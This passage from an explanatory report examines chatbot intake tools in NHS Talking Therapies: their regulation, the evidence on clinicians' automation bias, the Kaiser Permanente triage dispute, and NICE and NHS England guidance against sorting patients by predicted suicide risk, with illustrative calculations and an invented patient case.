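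NICE's evaluation did not cover recovery or diagnostic accuracy, so the committee's recommendation does not depend on either study's recovery figures. NICE can consider those figures when it looks at the tools again.

### Device classes, safety standards and who signs

The position relies on regulation as well as the clinician. Medical device law covers the product, and NHS safety standards cover both the product and how each service uses it.

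| Safeguard | Who is responsible | What they sign or issue |
|---|---|---|
| Class I (Wysa's tool) | The manufacturer | Its own declaration that the product meets the rules |
| Class IIa (Limbic Access) | The manufacturer and an outside Approved Body | A declaration, and a certificate from the Approved Body |
| DCB0129 | The manufacturer's Clinical Safety Officer | A safety case for the product |
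| DCB0160 | The Clinical Safety Officer of the organisation using it | A safety case for the product in that organisation |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria | The NHS organisation buying it | An assessment of the company's answers on safety, data protection, security, compatibility and ease of use |

The UK classifies medical devices by risk, from Class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. The maker of a Class I device usually checks its own compliance and registers the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A Class IIa device needs certification from an Approved Body, an independent organisation that the regulator has authorised. Limbic told NICE that certification involves an outside audit at least once a year, including a review of the evidence for the device's clinical claims.

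Limbic also argued that Wysa's tool was in the wrong class because it sorts referrals and gives clinicians reports to support their decisions. NICE passed the complaint to the MHRA, which confirmed that Class I was correct. Two chatbots that both look for signs of self-harm in what people write have therefore undergone very different amounts of outside scrutiny, although both comply with the rules. The MHRA is still working out how to handle such products. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), announced on 23 November, is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing ways to evaluate and regulate the safety of digital mental health tools.

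DCB0129 and DCB0160 are the NHS's clinical safety standards for health software. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The manufacturer also keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, how likely and how serious each one is, and what reduces the risk. The officer then approves a safety case, the written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the software to do the same for its own setting, with its own officer.

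The local safety case matters because clinician review is often one of the safeguards. For example, a manufacturer's log might list the hazard that the software fails to recognise a written statement of suicidal intent, with the safeguard that a clinician reads every referral on arrival. If an administrator at the service passes on only the referrals with a red flag, a referral that the software failed to flag won't reach a clinician. The manufacturer cannot know which arrangement each customer has, so the service's own officer has to notice the difference and either change the arrangement or record a higher risk.

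The two standards would address much of the worry about chatbots in triage if organisations followed them properly. But they regulate how organisations reason about risk and set no minimum for how many at-risk people a tool must detect. Neither standard requires a company or service to publish its safety case, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the reasoning is sound.

### Laws that require a professional's review

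Some American states have written the clinician's role into law. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The act lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping records, if they take full responsibility for its output. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, and a professional must review and approve any treatment recommendation it generates. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.

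So far this resembles NICE's position, but the act goes further. It bars professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states, or engage in therapeutic communication with clients, even if they review the output afterwards. The act defines therapeutic communication to include written exchanges intended to diagnose or address someone's mental health concerns, so a chatbot that asks about symptoms and works out a likely condition could fall within the ban. A company might reply that intake comes before therapy and that a questionnaire only records what people enter. That defence would be easier to make for the severity score, which is simple addition, than for a suggested diagnosis.

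Texas is more permissive. Its Senate Bill 1188, also from 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment if they tell patients they are using it and review AI-created records according to standards set by the state's medical board. Limbic's suggested problem would fit these rules quite well.

Both states make a professional answerable for the result. Neither act specifies what the professional must ask the patient before approving an AI system's output, so a clinician who reads a recommendation, finds it plausible and agrees may have done all that the law requires. In England the duty to carry out a clinician-led assessment comes mainly from NHS England's manual. UK data protection law also restricts important decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but that restriction would not normally apply when a clinician assesses the person and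 decides.

### When accepting the chatbot's answer is right

Some supporters go further and claim that the software may do parts of the job better than the people who would otherwise do them. If so, a clinician who accepts its answer is not necessarily being careless.

Clinical experts told NICE that the routine information collected by less experienced staff is often insufficient and leads to incorrect diagnoses. NHS England added that services often mistake OCD, panic disorder, social anxiety disorder and PTSD for depression or generalised anxiety. A newly qualified PWP with a full diary may skip a screening question when a call runs late, or stop asking about other conditions once depression seems to explain the symptoms. A scripted chatbot asks each question in the same words every time. It will also repeat any mistake in the script with every patient, but a consistent error is easier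 to find and fix.

Limbic's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Its model matched the end-of-treatment diagnosis more often than clinicians did at the first assessment, although the model may have been allowed two predictions per patient and the clinicians only one.

Suppose, though, that a fair comparison also favoured the software. In an invented group of 100 patients, the chatbot names the right condition for 80 and the clinician, working alone, for 75. They are both right about 65 patients and both wrong about 10. The chatbot alone is right about 15, and the clinician alone about 10. The difference in their overall accuracy comes entirely from the cases where only one of them is right:

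chatbot's lead = cases only the chatbot gets right − cases only the clinician gets right = 15 − 10 = 5

A clinician who always followed their own view would be right 75 times, and one who always accepted the chatbot's would be right 80 times. Always accepting is better if the clinician can't tell who is right when they disagree. A clinician who could always tell, by asking further questions whenever they disagreed with the chatbot, would be right 90 times. They could gain at most 10 cases over always accepting, because there are only 10 that the chatbot gets wrong and the clinician gets right.

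Clinicians need to form their own impression of the patient, because one who reads the chatbot's suggestion first and then looks for symptoms that fit it may never notice a disagreement. A clinician may be right to trust a suggestion of PTSD backed by a high score on a PTSD questionnaire, and still be wrong to let it replace the rest of the screening.

The argument for accepting the chatbot's diagnosis does not apply to its risk flag. Limbic's comparison covers only diagnoses, and a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis can correct it over several weeks of treatment. The clinician has to ask about suicidal thoughts again, however accurate the software was at intake, because a person who denied them to a chatbot may answer differently when someone asks by telephone three weeks later, or may have become suicidal since.

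## The case that clinician review becomes a formality

Sceptics of chatbot intake doubt that clinicians question patients again. They expect review to become a formality in which the clinician takes the call, signs the record and is answerable if something goes wrong, but accepts what the software reported. In a substantive review, the clinician gathers or weighs evidence independently and could reach a different conclusion. Both kinds of review can leave much the same entry in the patient's record.

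Suppose the software misses Dana's remark that her children would manage better without her. A PWP in her second year has a 30-minute slot and two minutes to read the report, which begins with "low risk" and suggests PTSD. She starts with the crash. Dana's flashbacks and fear of driving are real, and they take up most of the call. With five minutes left and a safety plan still to write, the PWP says, "You told us you weren't having any thoughts of harming yourself. Is that still right?" Dana says yes, and the record will show that a clinician assessed her risk and agreed with the chatbot's rating.

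Clinician review is more likely to become a formality when appointments are short, and both companies advertise the time their tools save. NICE records a saving of 12.7 minutes per assessment for Limbic Access and 16 to 21 minutes for Wysa's tool. Clinical experts told the NICE committee that services would use this time for better conversations rather than cut face-to-face time. But one service using Wysa's tool halved the length of most of its appointments, which by Wysa's figures left 9 to 14 fewer minutes for everything except routine questions. The experts also expect the number of people treated each year to rise substantially over the next five years, and shortening appointments is one of the few ways to assess more people without hiring more staff.

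### Following a wrong suggestion, and failing to look

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, without adequate checking. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information, whatever its source. A GP's letter that begins "this patient is depressed" can anchor a clinician as firmly as a chatbot can.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into two types. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A PWP makes this error by recording depression for a patient with PTSD because the chatbot suggested it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Never asking Dana about her children would be an error of this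 type.

When a chatbot misses risk, it usually does so by failing to raise a flag. This leaves the clinician nothing to disagree with and gives nobody a reason to contact the person before the assessment. If the chatbot wrongly suggests depression, the clinician can see the suggestion, and a patient who describes flashbacks will contradict it. A "low risk" tag is a partial exception, because the clinician is relying on something written, but the result is still that nobody asks the patient about the risk.

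Better software can make it harder for clinicians to catch the cases it misses. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who refer themselves are at serious risk. A PWP who assesses ten people a week meets one of them about every two weeks. The service then adopts a chatbot that flags 40 of the 50, along with 100 people who are not at serious risk, and senior staff take all the flagged referrals. Of the 860 people left, 10 are at serious risk, or one in 86, and the PWP now meets one about every two months. Finding 40 people early is a large benefit. But the PWP learns from experience, correctly, that unflagged people are almost never at serious risk, and may stop looking for the ten the chatbot missed.

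### Experiments with wrong recommendations

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice. They asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, five without help and twelve with a recommendation that the researchers had invented but attributed to a machine-learning model. One recommendation in three was wrong. Five experienced specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

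The clinicians averaged 0.357 without help and 0.299 when the recommendation was wrong. That drop is equivalent to changing about six decisions in every 100 from the best drug to the worst. The effect is small (Cohen's *d* of 0.16, about a sixth of the typical spread in scores) but unlikely to be chance. Correct recommendations raised the average only to 0.384, a rise that could be chance. Across all the scenarios with a recommendation, the clinicians averaged 0.356, almost the same as without help, although the simulated model would have scored 0.667 alone. The low unaided score suggests that prescribers and specialists often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible.

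The clinicians were about as confident when the recommendation was wrong as when they had no recommendation. They did worst, averaging 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a short list of the features in the patient's history that had supposedly produced it. Limbic's report gives similarly brief reasons for its suggestions. Reasons make a suggestion easier to check, but they may also make a wrong one more convincing.

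Other experiments found more resistance to AI. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) tested how psychiatrists rated treatment recommendations and summaries of notes, some correct and some not, that were attributed to either AI or another psychiatrist. The psychiatrists rated summaries lower when they believed AI had written them. They also rated treatment recommendations attributed to AI lower, but only the correct ones, so their general distrust of AI did little to protect them from its mistakes.

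In the study closest to intake, *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI triage system. Participants were more willing to accept advice that matched their own initial diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that didn't. Health Education England warns NHS staff against accepting a suggestion uncritically because it fits their intuition, or rejecting one without due consideration because it doesn't.

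These results suggest that clinicians do not simply obey software. They are less reassuring about chatbot referrals, because a PWP who reads the chatbot's report first has no initial diagnosis of their own to compare it with.

The most recent experiment suggests that inexperienced clinicians are worse at catching a tool's errors. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 paediatric clinicians and trainees to decide from written records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each reviewed two cases with a tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis, and two without it. When the tool was wrong, fully trained clinicians made the right decision in four of six cases, and trainees in none of four. When it was right, trainees were correct in 11 of 16 decisions, slightly more often than the trained clinicians.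 Participants' confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong.

Ten decisions are far too few to establish how often trainees follow bad advice, but in one case the tool's mistake resembled a missing risk flag. The tool wrongly suggested that a child did not have autism, although the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that the child did. Only two of the six people who saw the suggestion decided correctly. But three of the six who read the same notes without the tool also got it wrong, so people can overlook a plain statement even without a wrong suggestion.

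Two experiments from other branches of medicine support the point about experience. One of them, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), tested the diagnosis of ear infections. Wrong advice misled medical students most and, overall, did not mislead doctors with at least 11 years' experience. In every group, the advice did more good than harm.

The other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, found a much larger effect than the one by Jacobs and colleagues. In it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

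The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not build up trust in any of them. A PWP who uses one chatbot's reports every day, and finds them mostly right, is closer to the radiologists' position. PWPs are also often early in their careers. For both reasons, the small effect in the antidepressant experiment is not very reassuring, although rating a mammogram is a very different task and PWPs may not make as many mistakes as the radiologists did.

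### What the report selects

NHS England and clinical and patient experts told NICE that software could mislead clinicians by presenting information selectively. This can happen even if every item in the report is accurate. A report that begins with a suggested problem and the scores that support it encourages the clinician to ask about that problem. A recent bereavement or a threatened eviction has no questionnaire of its own, so it may appear only in the free text further down.

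All referral information is somewhat selective. GPs leave things out of letters, and administrators taking notes by telephone write down what seems important, but what gets left out varies from one writer to the next. If software tends to overlook indirect remarks about suicide, every clinician who relies on its summary will tend to overlook them too.

NICE gives no example of this causing a wrong diagnosis, and the same experts thought that fuller information before the assessment could make diagnoses more accurate. Their concern was about diagnosis, but it applies at least as well to risk. If the software missed Dana's remark, her risk section would be misleading even though every entry in it was correct. Patient experts also worried that a tool might make implicit judgements about a person's condition and so influence their treatment without a formal assessment.

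### Practitioners' objections and the dispute at Kaiser Permanente

*Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (2026), a review of research on mental health staff, found that many worry about AI's ability to interpret severe distress and subtle cues between people, and are especially concerned about its use in risk assessment. These opinions do not establish how often AI makes mistakes in these tasks.

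The most detailed objections come from California, where the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) is in dispute with Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit that insures and treats patients. According to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, the union represents 2,400 of Kaiser's behavioural health staff in the north of the state.

Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) reported a complaint about Kaiser's telephone triage in Southern California in April of that year. In July, NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025) made a similar allegation about Northern California. The union alleges that Kaiser replaced licensed triage therapists there with unlicensed staff, who read scripted questions and use an algorithm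 to decide when someone needs to see a therapist.

In a further complaint, NUHW (2026) says that therapists typically spent 10 to 15 minutes on a triage call, while calls with unlicensed staff usually last less than three. Callers whose answers suggest self-harm or harm to others go to a licensed clinician, but the union's therapists say that no clinician reviews the decisions about everyone else. Similarly, an administrator at one NHS service forwards only the referrals with a red flag, although everyone who passes triage there is due a full assessment.

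The same complaint describes Kaiser's online "E-Visit" for anxiety and depression. It asks all seven GAD-7 questions but only eight of the nine in the PHQ-9, and item 9 is the one missing. The opening page tells people who have thoughts of harming themselves to telephone their local clinic instead. After that, the questions the union lists contain nothing about suicide that could raise a flag. The union recorded what the tool offered on four occasions between April and June 2026:

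| Severity of answers | PHQ-9 score (eight questions) | GAD-7 score | What the tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps, classes, or contacting a clinic |
| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with the same company |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with a different company, or therapy at Kaiser |

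The tool gave each recommendation within seconds. In the minimal case, it stopped after the first four questions, so a person who plays down their symptoms at the start may never see the rest. In the severe case, with the highest possible score on every question, the tool did not mention an urgent appointment.

Kaiser rejects the union's account. In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), a spokesperson said the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that patients can call a live person at any stage. Kaiser states on its website that a health professional reviews the answers to its e-visits and replies within four hours. The union's timestamps show that no clinician could have reviewed the answers before the recommendation appeared, but they do not rule out a later review. By then, the patient may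 already have booked virtual therapy or gone away with an app. If no clinician reviews the answers at all, that is a more serious problem than nominal review.

The union's evidence on harm is mainly testimony. A triage clinician told Romeo (2026), in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, that her team had shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years. Another therapist told CalMatters that she now sees more severely ill patients who have waited about two weeks because the new system classified them as able to wait. Neither account includes a count of cases in which risk was missed. The union also has a bargaining interest, since it is negotiating a contract and wants Kaiser to promise not to replace therapists with AI, which Kaiser has resisted. A KQED reporter said Kaiser hopes its note-taking software will let clinicians see more patients a day,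 so time saved at Kaiser may not go toward longer conversations.

The Department of Managed Health Care, the state regulator, is investigating the complaint. In a February 2025 survey that NUHW quotes, the department had already found that Kaiser could not show enough oversight to ensure that patients received suicide risk screening. That finding covered Kaiser's behavioural health services in general, not the E-Visit specifically. Gokhale (2026) reported in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* that the city's Board of Supervisors has since adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care. Kaiser's relations with its other unions are better. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement with a different group of unions that gives workers a say in decisions about AI.

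### How far the experiments apply to chatbot referrals

Defenders of chatbot intake can fairly object that none of these experiments involved a wrong or missing suicide-risk flag, so the error rates for antidepressants or mammograms can't be applied to missed suicide risk. Clinicians may well be more careful about suicide because they are trained to ask every patient about it. Asking routinely is a good defence against missing a risk that the software failed to flag, since it doesn't depend on a prompt. But most of the experiments tested how people responded to a wrong suggestion, so they provide little evidence either way about what clinicians do when the software flags nothing.

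The objection that the experiments used written cases is weaker. Written cases are fairly realistic, because at triage a clinician or administrator also reads about someone who is not there. The error rate is less realistic, since Jacobs and colleagues made a third of the recommendations wrong, which a service would hardly tolerate. With a more accurate tool, clinicians would see fewer mistakes but might also be less alert to them.

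The strongest objection to this case is that the clinician goes on to talk to the patient. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment could not ask the patient anything, whereas a PWP can hear Dana hesitate and ask why. This could fully correct a missed flag if the call is long enough and the PWP asks an open question. Dana can answer "Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?" freely, but if the PWP asks "You told us you weren't having any thoughts of harming yourself. Is that still right?", she has to contradict her earlier answer to disclose them. Even a careful call cannot protect patients while they wait for it. Limbic's own test with wrong suggestions and its survey of PWPs are more direct evidence than the antidepressant experiment of what clinicians do with its reports.

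## The case against sorting patients by predicted suicide risk

Supporters and sceptics of chatbot intake disagree about whether clinicians will check the software's risk level properly. National guidance in England suggests a different problem, which is that categories such as low, medium and high predict suicide too poorly to guide care, whoever assigns them. If Dana's PWP set the chatbot's report aside, questioned her carefully and independently rated her "low risk", the review would be substantive but, on this view, the rating would still be of little use.

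### What NICE and NHS England want services to stop doing

NICE's guideline *Self-harm* (NG225, 2022) covers people who have self-harmed. NICE advises staff not to use risk tools, scales, or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, applies the same rules to all mental health practitioners in England, including those whose patients have never harmed themselves. NHS England calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable" and asks services to remove them from electronic records. A year later, Mircea and colleagues still placed a risk level at the top of the report that Limbic Access adds to those records. NICE advises against risk categories in one guideline but permits Limbic Access in another, although it assessed the product only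 as a way of collecting information.

NHS England's main argument is what it calls the low-risk paradox. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

The ratings can still be informative despite that figure. Suppose services rate 95% of their patients as low risk (an invented share) and 80% of the deaths occur among them. The other 5% of patients then account for 20% of the deaths, so they are almost five times as likely to die as patients in the low-risk group. But a service that concentrated on the higher-risk group would have overlooked four out of five of the people who died.

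### How well the categories predict suicide

The best-known test of suicide risk categories is *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 37 studies. Each study defined a high-risk group by combining two or more characteristics, such as a previous attempt, a depressed mood or a score on a scale. The studies followed 315,309 people who were psychiatric patients or had harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Over an average of about five years, 3,114 of them died by suicide.

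Of the people classed as high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide (the positive predictive value), compared with 0.9% of those classed as lower-risk. Sensitivity was 56%, so 44% of the people who died by suicide had been classed as lower-risk. Specificity was 79%, meaning that 79% of the people who did not die by suicide had been classed as lower-risk.

The odds of suicide were almost five times as high in the high-risk groups. That is a strong association, but probably an overestimate, because studies with weaker results seem less likely to have been published. Correcting for this reduced the ratio to about three. Results also varied enormously between studies. Studies published since 2000 did no better than older ones, with one exception. Researchers who used machine learning to select from 421 facts about American soldiers in psychiatric hospitals found odds 22 times as high in their high-risk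 group. They had far more information to draw on than a nine-minute chatbot referral collects.

Clinicians may have treated the high-risk patients more intensively and so prevented some deaths, which would make the risk categories in the analysis by Large and colleagues look less accurate than they were. The analysis also tested scales and statistical models, and Large and colleagues found no studies of the informal judgement that clinicians use every day.

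The evidence that clinicians do no better is thinner. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) covers two British studies of hospital patients who had self-harmed. In one, mental health staff were no better overall than emergency department staff at identifying who would self-harm again within a year. In the other, psychiatrists were no better than mental health nurses. The studies suggest that extra training does not make the ratings more accurate, but they measured repeated self-harm rather than suicide.

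### Why most alarms are false

The predictive value is low mostly because suicide is rare. Suppose 100,000 people refer themselves to a service and 100 of them will die by suicide over the next few years (an invented rate). The table compares a test as accurate as the categories Large and colleagues studied with a much better one, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Sensitivity 56%, specificity 79% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% |
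|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and later die by suicide | 56 | 90 |
| Flagged, and do not | 20,979 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged, and later die by suicide | 44 | 10 |
| Not flagged, and do not | 78,921 | 89,910 |

The positive predictive value is the first row divided by the sum of the first two:

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

With the ordinary test, 56 of 21,035 alarms are correct, or about 0.3%. With the better test, 90 of 10,080 are correct, or 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 alarms are still false. The false alarms come from the 99,900 people who would not die by suicide. That group is so large that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are true cases.

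Large and colleagues found 5.5%, well above both results, because suicide was more common among their patients. If 2,000 of the 100,000 people were going to die by suicide, about 5% of those the ordinary test flagged would be among them. The same tool therefore looks worse in a service for anxiety and depression than in a psychiatric ward.

The predictive value applies only to the people a tool flags, but people who reject risk tools sometimes treat it as the tool's accuracy for everyone. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asks training bodies to teach the NICE guideline, gives the tools a predictive value below 5% and concludes that they are "wrong over 95% of the time". In the example, the ordinary test puts 79% of all 100,000 people in the right group. That figure doesn't show that the test is useful either,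 since a program that labelled everybody low risk would be right about 99.9% of them without flagging anyone.

### Deaths after an answer of "not at all"

Chatbots rely partly on item 9 of the PHQ-9. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) tested how well that question predicts suicide, using 1.2 million questionnaires from 509,945 adult outpatients in four American health systems. Over two years, about 0.04% of people who answered "not at all" died by suicide, compared with 0.19% of those who answered "nearly every day".

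But 28 of the 78 suicides (36%) that occurred within 30 days of a questionnaire followed an answer of "not at all", as did 39% of the suicide attempts. False alarms were also as common as expected. The researchers had death records for 166,543 questionnaires with any other answer, and 50 of these, about one in 3,300, were followed by a suicide within 30 days.

The share of suicides that follow an answer of "not at all" depends heavily on who fills in the form. In the same group's earlier study of one of these health systems, published in 2013, 9 of 46 people who died by suicide (20%) had given that answer every time. Most of those patients were being treated for depression. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration followed 391,492 patients for up to two years, and 71.6% of the 310 who died by suicide had answered "not at all" on their most recent questionnaire. Most of these patients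 had filled in the form at a routine primary care visit, and nearly nine in ten of all the patients gave that answer the first time. People who refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies are probably more like the depression patients than the veterans, but the 20% figure may not apply to them.

Some people who die by suicide after answering "not at all" hid their suicidal thoughts because they were ashamed of them or feared being sent to hospital. Others answered truthfully and became suicidal later. NHS England points to evidence that many people who act on suicidal impulses had no plan or intention to do so even minutes beforehand. A better-worded question might help with people who hide their thoughts, but no question at intake can detect thoughts a person has not yet had.

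### What clinicians should do instead

NHS England replaces the rating with a conversation in three parts. The practitioner first explores what is happening in the person's life, including any suicidal thoughts. The two then agree on a safety formulation, which covers at least the person's current difficulty in staying safe, what makes them more likely to act on suicidal impulses, and what makes them less likely to. Finally, the practitioner helps the person plan what to do.

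Suppose Dana's PWP has read her whole referral and asks, "What did you mean when you wrote that the kids would manage better without you?" NHS England tells practitioners to find out what is behind remarks like this. Dana explains that she feels like a burden now that she can't drive the children to school. The feeling is worst at night, after a nightmare about the crash and a few glasses of wine, and twice she has thought about taking all her painkillers. The feeling eases when her sister is there.

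The safety plan follows from these details. NHS England gives a six-step example by the researchers Stanley and Brown:

1. the signs that a crisis may be coming, which for Dana include a second night without sleep
2. what she can do on her own
3. people and places that take her mind off it
4. whom she can ask for help, starting with her sister
5. professionals and crisis lines
6. making her surroundings safer, for instance by having her sister keep the painkillers

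The PWP needs to know about the wine, the painkillers and the sister, and a rating of low, medium or high would not include any of these. She never needs to decide how likely Dana is to die.

NHS England's guidance also criticises the closed question "Can you keep yourself safe?", because it reveals little about the person and makes them responsible for the answer. Limbic's report includes the person's answer to a very similar question as part of its evidence about risk. NHS England advises against asking leading questions or taking a denial at face value. A PWP who asks Dana whether it is "still right" that she has no thoughts of harming herself is asking a leading question and taking her earlier denial at face value.

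Practitioners may still ask directly about suicidal thoughts, intentions and plans, as part of a wider conversation. *New guidance for self-harm*, an editorial on the NICE guideline, suggests that how clinicians carry out an assessment may matter even more than what it covers. A scripted chatbot can cover the topics, but whether Dana talks about the painkillers probably depends more on how the PWP responds when she first hesitates.

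### Objections to the guidance

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's recommendations are much firmer than its evidence justifies. Fazel helped develop some of the risk tools that the guideline discourages, but NICE's own documents support much of the criticism.

NICE's reviewers looked for studies of whether risk assessment, including assessment by AI, changes what happens to patients, but found none. They used the two comparisons of different professionals instead, and the committee based most of its recommendations on its members' experience. Members had seen services withhold care from people rated low risk, and they worried that a fixed category would lead staff to miss new dangers. The committee decided against recommending research on machine learning because it thought new evidence was unlikely to affect practice.

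Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that denial of care is a valid concern, but point out that nobody has tested whether it happens more often with risk tools than without them. They criticise NICE for leaving out the many studies of how accurately tools predict suicide, and NHS England for extending the advice to all patients without a new review. They do not want services to adopt prediction tools before proper testing, and note that a trial of one is under way in American mental health clinics.

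They are right that the harm from risk tools is largely unproven. The recommended alternative also lacks evidence, because NICE found no study comparing patients whose clinicians wrote a formulation with patients whose clinicians did not. The evidence against the tools' accuracy is stronger. NICE's review included two studies but not Large and colleagues' analysis, which would have strengthened the case against risk categories. Newer models may be more accurate, but the table shows how accurate they would have to be before a service could safely give less attention to the people they did not flag.

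### A flag as a reason to telephone today

A risk flag can mean only that a person may be in danger now and that somebody should telephone them today. A clinician can find out whether they are in danger by asking them. The flag does not have to predict suicide, which would mean estimating the chance of an event that may be years away and depends on things that have not happened yet.

This makes the flag easier to test, because a service can compare it with what clinicians learn when they call. It also means that a larger share of flags will be correct, because far more people are in serious danger or distress on a given day than will ever die by suicide. In the invented service described earlier, where 50 of every 1,000 people who referred themselves were at serious risk, the chatbot flagged 40 of them along with 100 others. Its false alarm rate was about the same as that of the better test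 in the table, but 29% of its flags were right, compared with less than 1% of that test's. A false alarm leads only to a telephone call to someone who has already asked for help.

NHS England's guidance allows for this. It tells practitioners to take urgent action when someone's safety requires it, and to tell colleagues clearly how worried they are and how soon somebody should act, for example by saying "I'm very concerned about their safety today". Seyedsalehi and Fazel also cite a recent trial of software that uses a prediction only to prompt an in-person assessment.

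Simon and colleagues found that, among people who answered "nearly every day" to item 9, about one in 500 attempted suicide within a week and about one in 30 did so within two years. They conclude that predicting suicidal behaviour in the short term is not feasible, and that the thoughts reported on item 9 are a sign of lasting vulnerability. A same-day call is therefore justified because the person is suffering and may need help, not because the service can predict who will attempt suicide that week. Even if the call is reassuring, a clinician who treats the person six months later still needs to know about the answer.

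Services also have to decide which answers should prompt a call. In Simon and colleagues' data, about 17% of questionnaires had an answer other than "not at all". At that rate, a service with 4,834 to 7,435 chatbot referrals a year, the range NICE's reviewers estimated, would make about 15 to 24 calls a week if it called everyone who gave such an answer. Calling only those who answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" would reduce that to between five and nine. But this narrower rule would have included only about 36% of the people who attempted suicide within a month, compared with 61% under the wider rule. The number of calls would probably be higher in practice under either rule, because everyone who uses the chatbot is looking for help with their mental health.

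A service can be justified in calling someone sooner because the software flagged them, but not in asking unflagged patients fewer questions. Everyturn used risk factors as well as symptom severity to decide how long an assessment to book. A service that books a short appointment because the software found no risk is using a risk category to ration care, which comes close to what NICE advises against.

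### What the report should put in place of a risk level

A report that opens with "low risk" makes a claim about Dana that the software cannot support. It knows what she typed and selected at ten on a Sunday evening, and that is what the report should give the clinician. Her report could change along these lines:

| Current style | Wording closer to the guidance |
|---|---|
| Low risk | No clinician has spoken to Dana about her safety yet. |
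| High risk | Telephone Dana today. She wrote: "the kids would manage better without me." |
| Item 9 score: 0 | On Sunday at 10pm, Dana answered "not at all" to the question about being better off dead or self-harm. |
| No risk phrases detected | The software found no listed phrases. Please read what Dana wrote in full. |
| Says she can keep herself safe | (Leave out, and ask Dana what has been on her mind.) |

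The new wording gives the clinician something to do and does not suggest that anyone has already assessed Dana. The date shows the PWP how old the answer is. Replacing "low risk" with "no flag" would help much less, because a busy clinician could easily read both the same way.

An instruction to "telephone today" differs from a "high risk" category because it no longer applies once somebody has made the call, whereas the category can stay in the record and influence every later decision about the person's care. Both mean that staff deal with some people before others, but any service that cannot call everybody at once has to do that.

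Some NHS organisations have already changed how they record risk. CHFT, an NHS trust, rebuilt the adult risk screen in its electronic record around the three parts of NHS England's approach, according to its staff notice *Self harm and suicide screening changes in EPR*. Staff still make an initial assessment when they treat someone for self-harm, and use it to plan for the person's immediate safety.

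## Whether clinicians re-examine the chatbot's findings or accept them

Better wording in the report helps only if clinicians ask their own questions, and the evidence on whether they do is mostly indirect. Limbic and Wysa gave NICE data on how long assessments take, how well clinicians identify the main problem and how often treatment changes later, but not on how often clinicians overrule the software. Most of this material is in NICE's *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, a set of committee papers that includes the Liverpool team's data tables.

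### Forty clinicians and forty example referrals

In 2022 Limbic tested whether mistakes by its machine-learning model would mislead clinicians. The company trained 40 clinicians to use the tool, gave them a quiz and showed them 40 example referrals. The model had chosen the right extra anxiety questionnaire in 20 of these and the wrong one in the other 20. The clinicians picked each person's main problem and two most likely problems, with and without the extra questionnaire. Limbic compared their choices with the person's actual diagnosis.

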